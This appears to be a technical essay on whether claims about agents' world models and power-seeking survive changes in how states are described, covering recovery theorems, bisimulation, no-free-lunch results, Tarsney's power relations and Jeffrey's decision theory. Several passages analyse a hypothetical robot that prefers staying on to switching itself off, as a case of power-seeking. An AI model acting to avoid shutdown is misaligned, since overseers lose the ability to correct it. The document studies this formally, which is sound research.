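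A model trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a legal turn, and a linear map could recover the taxi's current intersection from its activations 91 per cent of the time. Yet the model treated equivalent routes alike in only 10 per cent of tests. A model trained on random walks did so in 50 per cent. Besides the location, the activations contained other information about the route that also affected the output.

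The failure to merge caused practical problems. When the researchers forced the model trained on shortest routes to take the legal turn it ranked lowest at one step in ten, only 6 per cent of its routes remained valid. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns. In a similar study, the language model GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle but treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21 per cent of the time. These models are old, and the training method also matters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that when a model learns to predict several steps ahead instead of one, its activations for different routes to the same position and goal become more alike.

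### What rewards make an agent distinguish

Reinforcement learning might produce coarser groupings, since an agent can ignore any difference that never affects its reward. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) groups a reasoning model's histories by what the model would do next. Before training, the policy is almost random everywhere, so nearly all histories fall into one class. Later in training, reasoning paths for different problems begin to share intermediate steps, and many histories again fall into a few classes. A system can therefore treat situations alike either because it has learned that they are equivalent or because it has learned nothing, and only a test of its competence can show which is true.

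Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves how much an agent loses by merging histories it should keep apart. Suppose the robot has to bet on whether the dock's charger will work. After one history the charger works with probability 0.9, and after another with probability 0.1. If the robot's memory is the same after both, it makes the same bet and is right half the time on average. If it could tell the histories apart, it would be right 90 per cent of the time. To perform well, an agent must therefore separate histories that call for different confident bets, but it need not make distinctions that its tasks never test.

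For any fixed set of tasks, the coarsest division that suffices for all of them treats two situations as the same if every task has the same answer in both. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proves that this division is unique apart from the names of its parts. It still depends on which tasks someone chooses. If the only task is to report the room, all 3,000 dock images form one state. If the robot must also report whether the lamp is on, they form two.

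A successful system also doesn't have to use the coarsest division. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) considers a source with eight possible short histories, which one can group in 4,140 ways. A representation with eight states predicts the next observation exactly as well as one with four, so predictive accuracy alone doesn't favor the smaller one. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the general result that adding unused information to a sufficient representation doesn't reduce accuracy. An agent that has to merge the dust arrangements to save memory will probably do so, but the reward for docking doesn't otherwise favor merging them.

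### Recovering a world model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, look only at an agent's choices. Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. Goals can have up to n steps in sequence, such as "reach the Kitchen, then the Dock", and can offer alternatives. The agent counts as general if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

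$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate comes from the agent's choice between two tasks. The theorem requires that an agent can get from any state to any other, so suppose the robot's doors no longer lock. The robot must try to dock from the Hall 100 times, and its first action commits it either to at most k successes or to more than k. A perfect agent commits to "more than k" until k reaches 80 and then switches, which shows that docking succeeds about 80 per cent of the time. For an imperfect agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate's error is at most about 0.06.

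In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal and still contain no information about the transition probabilities.

In the proof, the set of states is given, the agent observes them fully, and the goals are defined over them. A robot could be general over the four rooms but very bad at "dock with the lamp dim". Its policy would then reveal the four-state model but might reveal nothing about the lamp. If the robot is also general over the six states that include the lamp settings, its policy reveals both models, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

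Later versions relax other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and don't see the whole state, but still fixes the sets of states and actions first. Nayebi requires good performance only on average. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies each transition separately, because real agents are better at some tasks than others. A forecaster could use this to learn which distinctions an agent can act on when asked. But in all these results the goal comes from outside, so they don't show which distinctions matter to the agent when nobody specifies one.

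### Do different systems converge?

If all capable systems ended up with the same representation, a forecaster might learn the division of states from existing systems and apply it to future ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues found that representations in different models became more similar as the models became more capable. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, whatever their architecture or type of data.

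In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that the size of the networks inflated some of these scores. If a researcher compares every layer of one network with every layer of another and keeps the highest score, deeper networks will score higher by chance alone. When Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the data and corrected for it, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

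Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so it remains open whether representations converge overall. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a different objection to the hypothesis, that models might agree because they have picked up the same spurious correlations rather than because they describe a single underlying reality.

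The surviving evidence is too weak to supply a list of states. Two networks can both represent a dock with a dim lamp as most similar to a dock with a bright one, even if only one of them acts the same way in both cases. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also notes that the neighbour-based and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. Nayebi proves that two agents that perform near-perfectly on the same tasks must divide histories the same way, apart from labels, but only if neither makes unnecessary distinctions. An agent can perform well and still make such distinctions, as the example with eight histories shows.

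### Representing a difference without valuing it

Even a complete map of a system's representation could mislead someone who wants to count its possible goals. Suppose the robot's network learns to predict its next camera image. Dust on the floor now will probably be there in the next image, so the network has to track it, and each arrangement of dust belongs to a different causal state. If a forecaster uses these causal states as the list of outcomes and the robot can rearrange the dust, a symmetric prior makes docking best for almost all goals. The network's own division of states has the same dust problem because prediction requires distinctions that may not matter to the robot's goals.

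Balcells and colleagues come close to showing such a distinction in a real model. They changed a language model's belief state in a direction that left the correct next-letter probabilities unchanged, and could still detect the change in later layers. They leave open whether the change influences predictions further ahead. Even if it does, a difference that affects a system's predictions need not affect what the system tries to bring about.

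Choices can mislead in the opposite direction. A robot without a lamp switch docks the same way however bright the lamp is, so its behaviour can't show whether it would prefer a dim lamp if it could choose. The division of states that its choices reveal depends on the options it has had.

An experiment on whether the robot is indifferent to the lamp would first have to establish that it can tell the settings apart, for example by asking it to dock only when the lamp is dim. The experimenters would then offer it a choice between Dock-dim and Dock-bright. A robot that always picks the left-hand button might do so out of habit, so they should give one setting a small disadvantage, such as a slightly longer route, and then move the disadvantage to the other. If the robot avoids the disadvantage both times, any preference it has between the settings is too weak to outweigh it. They should also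 offer each setting against the Kitchen, with the Kitchen's appeal adjusted until the robot is close to undecided, and check that changing the lamp doesn't change the robot's choice.

X's swap test could be adapted to show what happens inside the network. Just before the robot chooses, experimenters would replace the activations for a dim lamp with those for a bright one. If the robot's report of the lamp changes but its choice doesn't, the network represents the difference without using it for that choice. Experimenters should also run the test on a second robot deliberately trained to favour dim lamps. If the test doesn't detect that preference, a null result for the first robot could mean only that the test is weak. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a further check, which is to train copies of the system on many small new datasets and see whether what they learn about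 one setting carries over to the other.

Testing one pair isn't enough when a state has many parts. Even if the robot values any two arrangements of dust almost equally, the best of a million may be attractive enough to change which room it chooses. So the experimenters would also have to let the robot search for its favorite arrangement and measure how much it would give up to get it.

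## What a description-independent claim requires

Testing whether a robot cares about each arrangement of dust is slow, and nobody can run the test on a system that doesn't exist yet. A forecaster would do better with claims that hold however someone describes the states. But a claim that holds under every redescription may have very little content, so we have to decide which redescriptions a claim must hold under.

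### A prize in one of four boxes

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and a search method is a rule for deciding which box to open next. Any method that never opens the same box twice needs 2.5 openings on average to find the prize. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. Under the theorem, no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

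Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that methods tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A problem assigns a value to each box, and a set is closed if shuffling the values of any problem in it always gives a problem in the set. The four ways of hiding one prize form a closed set. If the prize can only be in box 1 or box 2, the set isn't closed. A method that opens those boxes first then needs 1.5 openings on average, and one that opens them last needs 3.5.

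Igel and Toussaint also cover problems with unequal probabilities. All methods tie if and only if the prior over problems is symmetric.

Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009) emphasise in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* that the proof needs no probability theory. If a method finds the same sequence of values in two arrangements, it must have opened the same boxes and found the same contents, so the arrangements are identical. Different arrangements therefore give different sequences. A fixed set of values has as many arrangements as there are orders in which a method could find them, so across all the arrangements, every method finds the values in each order exactly once.

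The power-seeking theorems also cover every rearrangement of a goal, but they don't produce a tie because the arrows between states stay fixed. A searcher can open any box at any time, whereas an agent in the seven-state example has to give up three final states to reach the fourth. Going right comes out ahead only because of those arrows, and splitting a state adds new ones.

To escape the tie in search, we have to leave out some problems, so that the remaining set isn't closed. Closed sets are rare. If each of the four boxes is either full or empty, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of problems are closed. But Igel and Toussaint point out in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that the closed sets might be the ones we care about. Their better argument for escaping the tie is that real problems have structure. For example, neighbouring points may never differ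 by the largest possible amount. A set of such problems isn't closed, because some shuffle puts the highest value next to the lowest.

This argument depends on which points are neighbours, and Igel and Toussaint prove that no neighbour relation stays the same under every shuffle of the points unless it treats all pairs alike. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) similarly argues that real learning problems share structure that suits neural networks. Listing possible problems can't establish this, because it is a claim about the world.

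Halpern and Koller show that probabilistic inference can survive some redescriptions. A reasoner who updates a prior on evidence reaches the same conclusions under a redescription exactly when every event on the old list of states has the same prior probability as its translation on the new one. These probabilities still match after updating. Uniform priors on the two lists match if each state splits into the same number of parts. In the seven-state example, splitting each of the four final states into five and letting the agent choose among the parts leaves 15 final states on the right and five below, so going right is still optimal for three quarters of goals.

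### Having every option and more

Some claims about power don't need a prior over goals at all. Tarsney compares positions by the lotteries over final outcomes that an agent there can bring about by choosing a plan. He defines four ways in which one position can be stronger than another:

- Inclusion: the stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does, and at least one more.
- Interiority: for each lottery in the weaker position, the stronger one offers that lottery and every lottery close enough to it.
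- Permuted inclusion: inclusion holds after some rearrangement of the outcomes in the weaker position's lotteries.
- Permuted interiority: interiority holds after some such rearrangement.

Suppose the cleaning robot can switch itself off for the day. If it does, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone else cleans the kitchen. If it stays on, it can clean or make a mess, and so set the chance of a clean kitchen anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. Staying on is stronger by interiority, because 30 per cent lies strictly inside that range. The robot prefers to stay on whether it wants a clean kitchen or a dirty one. Tarsney proves that interiority makes the stronger position better for every goal except indifference among all outcomes. Inclusion guarantees only that the stronger position is never worse, and that it is better for some goals. Neither argument uses a symmetric prior.

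Merging two outcomes preserves inclusion, so a position that offered every lottery another offered still does. When we merge the outcomes, we add their probabilities, and the sum doesn't depend on the agent's position. A lottery that both positions offered therefore becomes the same merged lottery in both. The stronger position may lose its advantage, however. If its only extra option was a banana instead of an apple, the two positions become equal when we merge apple and banana into "fruit".

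Merging outcomes fully preserves interiority, as long as at least two remain. To shift a little probability from merged outcome A to merged outcome B, we can shift it from one of the original outcomes in A to one in B. The stronger position already offered every small shift between original outcomes, so it still offers every small shift between merged ones.

Splitting states can break both. Tarsney argues that survival satisfies inclusion "with a modicum of idealization", because an agent that survives can do nothing and so get the same lottery as a dead one. But if we split the state of the kitchen by whether the robot is on at the end of the day, "clean, robot off" and "clean, robot on but idle" become different outcomes. No lottery is then available both to a robot that stays on and to one that switches off, so a robot that likes being off can prefer to switch off. If we draw the four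 values independently from a normal distribution, staying on is best for about 66 per cent of goals, compared with virtually all before the split.

Interiority is even more sensitive to how states are described. If "clean" is split into two states by the result of a fair coin that someone else tosses, the robot can't shift probability from heads to tails. It therefore no longer has access to every nearby lottery, and interiority no longer ranks any position as stronger than another. Goals carried over from the original list of states are unaffected and still favour staying on.

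The permuted relations can fail in both directions. In the seven-state example, going right is stronger by permuted inclusion, but going down becomes stronger if we split state 3 into four states that the agent can choose among. Permuted interiority fails in the coin-toss example for the same reason as before.

Merging outcomes can change whether one position's lottery fits within another position's range. Suppose the first position gives an apple with probability 0.6, a banana with 0.2 and a cherry with 0.2, and lets the agent shift up to 0.05 of probability among them. The second gives the same fruits with fixed probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If we exchange apple and cherry in the second lottery, it falls inside the first position's range. But if we merge apple and banana into one outcome, the probabilities are within 0.05 of 0.8 and 0.2 in the first position, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the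 second. The second lottery is then outside the first position's range, whether or not we exchange the two remaining outcomes.

| Relation | How likely a random agent is to choose the stronger position | After merging | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | more likely than the weaker one | still at least as strong | can fail |
| Interiority | certain | survives | can fail |
| Permuted inclusion | at least as likely as the weaker one | can fail | can fail |
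| Permuted interiority | more likely than the weaker one | can fail | can fail |

If inclusion holds on the most detailed list that anyone would use, a version of it holds on every coarser list. But on a list as detailed as Gallow's grand worlds, which record the act itself, different acts have no lotteries in common. Similarly, Tarsney concedes that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is arguably impossible if we divide outcomes finely enough.

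He also proves that no relation can rank all positions and still predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with three of the four outcomes prefers the first position, which gives it a good outcome with probability 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is content with only one prefers the second, which gives it a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. A symmetric prior doesn't determine which kind of agent is more common. Splitting outcomes can also turn one kind into the other. If the one good outcome is split into 100 equally good ones, the agent is content with 100 of 103 outcomes.

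### Merging what no goal distinguishes

A modeller who has decided which goals to consider can use them to define the states, grouping together any that are bisimilar (alike in their rewards and transitions) under every one of those goals. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm for finding the groups. It starts with any grouping and divides groups until all the states in a group have the same chances of moving into each group. It makes no more groups than necessary.

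Take the robot with locking doors and a lamp that chance sets, and start by grouping the states that the goals can't distinguish:

| What the goals can distinguish | Groups at the end |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1 |
| the dock from everywhere else | 3 |
| each room | 4 |
| each room and each lamp setting | 6 |

In the second row, the algorithm starts with the docks in one group and everything else in another. It then separates the Hall, because the robot can reach the dock from there but not from the Kitchen or the Study. Splitting a dock by dust wouldn't add a group to any row, since the algorithm would merge the parts again. Irrelevant splits therefore don't change a tally over the final groups, as long as the modeller doesn't change which goals are allowed.

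*Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the standard definition of bisimulation relies on a single reward function. As *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) explains, a robot that learns which states to group together by opening door A may keep only the information about door A, and then it can't learn to open door B. Instead, the paper proposes keeping every variable the robot can control. This serves more tasks, but the model then includes anything the robot can move, even dust that is irrelevant to the task.

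*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that whenever a grouping fails, some function exposes the failure. Suppose we put all three docks in one group, although the latch is weak when the lamp is off. A function that equals 1 in the dock and 0 elsewhere has an expected value of 0.9 one step after Dock-off, compared with 1 after the other two docks, so Dock-off doesn't belong in their group.

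Exact bisimulation is also sensitive to tiny differences in reward. If a bright lamp adds 0.001 to the reward at each step, Dock-bright needs its own group. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between states. As *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains, the difference between two states' optimal values is at most this distance. With a discount factor of 0.9, the brighter lamp adds only 0.01 in total, so a modeller could ignore it.

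Bisimulation can separate states that are trace equivalent, meaning that each fixed sequence of actions produces the same observations with the same probabilities from either state. Castro and Panangaden compare the two relations in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose you win a game by calling a coin toss correctly, and the only observation we count is whether you win. In one version you see the coin before you call, and in the other you don't. Any fixed call wins half the time in both versions, but a player who can react to the coin always wins the first, so a definition of equivalence meant for agents has to separate them.

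### Deleting duplicate rows and columns

Rosas notes that the usual definition of bisimulation also compares actions by name. If the robot has three docking buttons and we merge the three docks, the robot still has three buttons, but they now do the same thing. Duplicate actions like these changed the mouse's score for goal-directedness.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, remove duplicates from both sides of a decision. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each act available to an agent, a column for each state of its environment, and the resulting world in each cell. In this version of one of their examples, someone can ask for chocolate, ask twice or not ask:

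| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Ask twice | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

The first two rows are identical, so we can delete one. All the columns differ. But suppose the person enjoys oranges and apples equally, and we merge them into "fruit". The first two columns are then the same, and so are the last two:

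| | No chocolate | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | fruit | chocolate |
| Don't ask | fruit | fruit |

Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if they are the same, apart from names, once we delete all duplicate rows and columns. Garrabrant and colleagues treat such frames as the same situation. Equivalent frames stay equivalent when we merge the same worlds in both.

We can also use the framework to compare agents. If a driver commits to avoiding a country road, she faces the same environment as before but has fewer acts to choose from, which makes her an "additive subagent" of her earlier self. This relation survives merging worlds for the same reason that inclusion does. It can fail if we split worlds by whether she made a commitment, because she can no longer reach the worlds in which she made none.

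Frames don't include probabilities, though Garrabrant and colleagues suggest adding them. If frames had probabilities, we would have to add a duplicate column's probability to the column that remains when we delete the duplicate. For example, if "only oranges" has a probability of 0.3 and "only apples" has 0.2, the combined column "no chocolate" has 0.5. Giving every column equal weight would violate Milnor's column duplication axiom, because deleting a duplicate would change the weights of the remaining columns.

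The worlds themselves are still the modeller's choice. If they record how often someone asked, "ask" and "ask twice" are different acts.

### Values that average

Merging oranges and apples was easy because the person liked them equally. If an agent prefers one to the other, it is unclear what value the merged outcome should have. A version of this problem troubled Savage. In his theory, probabilities belong to states, utilities belong to consequences, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Nobody can consider every detail when planning, so people use a small world that leaves most of them out. Savage had no guarantee that the best act in a small world would still be best in a larger one.

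The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which probability and utility apply to the same things, as Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage’s model of decision making*, explain. Those things are propositions, such as "the robot is in the dock". Schwarz writes Jeffrey's rule for the desirability of a proposition A as

$$\mathrm{Des}(A)=\sum_w V(w)\,P(w\mid A)$$

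V(w) is the value of a completely specific world w, and P(w | A) is its probability if A is true. If A and B can't both be true, it follows that

$$\mathrm{Des}(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,\mathrm{Des}(A)+P(B)\,\mathrm{Des}(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

For example, suppose the robot has a 0.4 probability of docking with the lamp off, 0.3 with it dim and 0.1 with it bright, and a 0.2 probability of failing to dock. If the three docking outcomes are worth 0.8, 1 and 1.8 respectively, then "dock" is worth their probability-weighted average, (0.32 + 0.3 + 0.18)/0.8 = 1. Splitting the dim outcome by dust and averaging again would give the same answer.

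The forum essay *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* describes a version of the theory by Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. This version has no most detailed list of worlds, because every proposition contains a more specific one. It also lets agents assign probabilities to their own acts and doesn't require them to rank acts they consider impossible. Savage's theory, by contrast, requires preferences even about an act that causes nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

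Jeffrey's rule also shows when a small world is safe. Suppose the robot can dock by the front door or the back door. The lamp is bright 90 per cent of the time when the robot docks by the front door and 10 per cent when it docks by the back door. A bright dock is worth 1, a dim one 0.4 and the Kitchen 0.6. Docking by the front door is worth 0.94 and by the back door 0.46. If the robot thinks it is equally likely to use either door, "dock" is worth 0.7. A planner who uses 0.7 for both doors will wrongly rank the back door above the Kitchen. Merging details is safe if the agent doesn't care about them, or if they have the same probabilities whichever act leads to the merged outcome.

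### A prior that survives splitting

To make a claim about most goals, we need a prior over goals that stays consistent when the list of outcomes changes, as Halpern and Koller's condition requires. Under Jeffrey's rule, this means that the value of a whole outcome must have the same distribution as the weighted average of the values of its parts.

Give each outcome a weight m, such as its probability, so that the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole. Draw the values independently, with the same mean for every outcome and a variance of s/m, where s is a constant. If we merge two outcomes with weights m₁ and m₂ and values v₁ and v₂, the variance of the merged value is

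$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{m_1v_1+m_2v_2}{m_1+m_2}\right)=\frac{m_1^2\,\frac{s}{m_1}+m_2^2\,\frac{s}{m_2}}{(m_1+m_2)^2}=\frac{s}{m_1+m_2}$$

This is the variance the rule assigns to an outcome of weight m₁ + m₂. If the values are normally distributed, their weighted average is too, so the entire distribution matches.

Equal variances fail this test, because if two halves have equal weights and a variance of 1 each, their average has a variance of only 1/2. For independent values, s/m is the only formula that works. If an outcome of weight m has variance V(m), then m²V(m) for a merged outcome must equal the sum of m²V(m) for its parts. This means m²V(m) is proportional to m, so V(m) is proportional to 1/m.

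Suppose the Dock, the Kitchen and the Study each have a weight of 1, and we split the dock into three lamp settings with a weight of 1/3 each. With normally distributed values, docking is best for these shares of goals:

| Description of the dock | Equal variances | Variance s/m |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 33% | 33% |
| Three states, with chance choosing equally among them | 29% | 33% |
| Three states, with the robot choosing | 60% | 72% |

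The new prior removes the effect of splitting when chance sets the lamp, but enlarges it when the robot sets the lamp, because smaller parts have more extreme values and the robot can pick the best one. With a million settings, docking would be best for almost every goal. This is consistent with Jeffrey's rule, since the one-state model leaves out the robot's ability to set the lamp, which matters if the robot cares strongly about the setting. But the prior is a strange model of what robots want. Correlated values would weaken the effect, as they did in the seven-state example, but using them requires specifying which outcomes are similar.

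The weights must also match the probabilities of the details. If the weights are equal but the three settings occur with probabilities 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, docking is best for 34 per cent of goals. When these probabilities depend on the act, as with the two doors, no single set of weights can match them for every act.

The prior replaces a choice of states with a choice of weights. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that formalising a choice further tends to move the problem rather than solve it, and that is true here. Using a prior still helps, because a modeller can no longer change the result by listing a passive detail. Anyone who disagrees with the result has to dispute a weight, and weights based on probabilities can be checked against observed frequencies.

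### Testing a new claim

These ideas suggest a procedure for checking a claim about agents:

1. Write down the outcomes, the agent's options and the goals the claim covers. Say whether it concerns one goal, every goal or most goals.
2. Delete duplicate acts and columns, and merge states that none of the goals can distinguish.
3. Pick a detail that seems irrelevant and split outcomes by it. Try a detail that chance sets, one that the agent controls and a record of the agent's idle actions. Each time, check the claim with the old goals carried over and again with the goals recounted.
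4. Merge outcomes on the side that has more of them, and check again.
5. If the answer changes, look for a premise that would prevent the change, such as a limit on what the agent cares about. Add it to the claim and look for evidence that it is true.

One example is the claim that agents seek free information. The statistician I. J. Good showed in the 1960s that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off, since the maximiser can ignore what it learns. Tarsney uses similar reasoning to count information as a form of power.

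Suppose the robot's charger is equally likely to be in the Kitchen or the Study, and the robot can enter only one of them. If it doesn't look first, it has a 50 per cent chance of charging. If it looks, it can choose any chance of charging from 0 to 100 per cent. When the only outcomes are "charged" and "not charged", every robot that prefers one to the other looks first.

The outcomes can also record whether the robot looked. If their values are independent and normal with equal variance, looking is best for 70 per cent of goals. If a robot that doesn't look has time to press one of ten buttons that do nothing, and the outcomes also record which one it pressed, looking is best for only 28 per cent of goals. Goals that depend only on the two original outcomes favour looking under all of these descriptions.

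The missing premise is that the robot cares about getting charged and doesn't care about looking or pressing buttons for their own sake. With that premise, the claim holds for each such robot and needs no prior. Engineers can look for evidence on the premise by giving the robot a charger it can already see and watching whether it still looks around or presses buttons.
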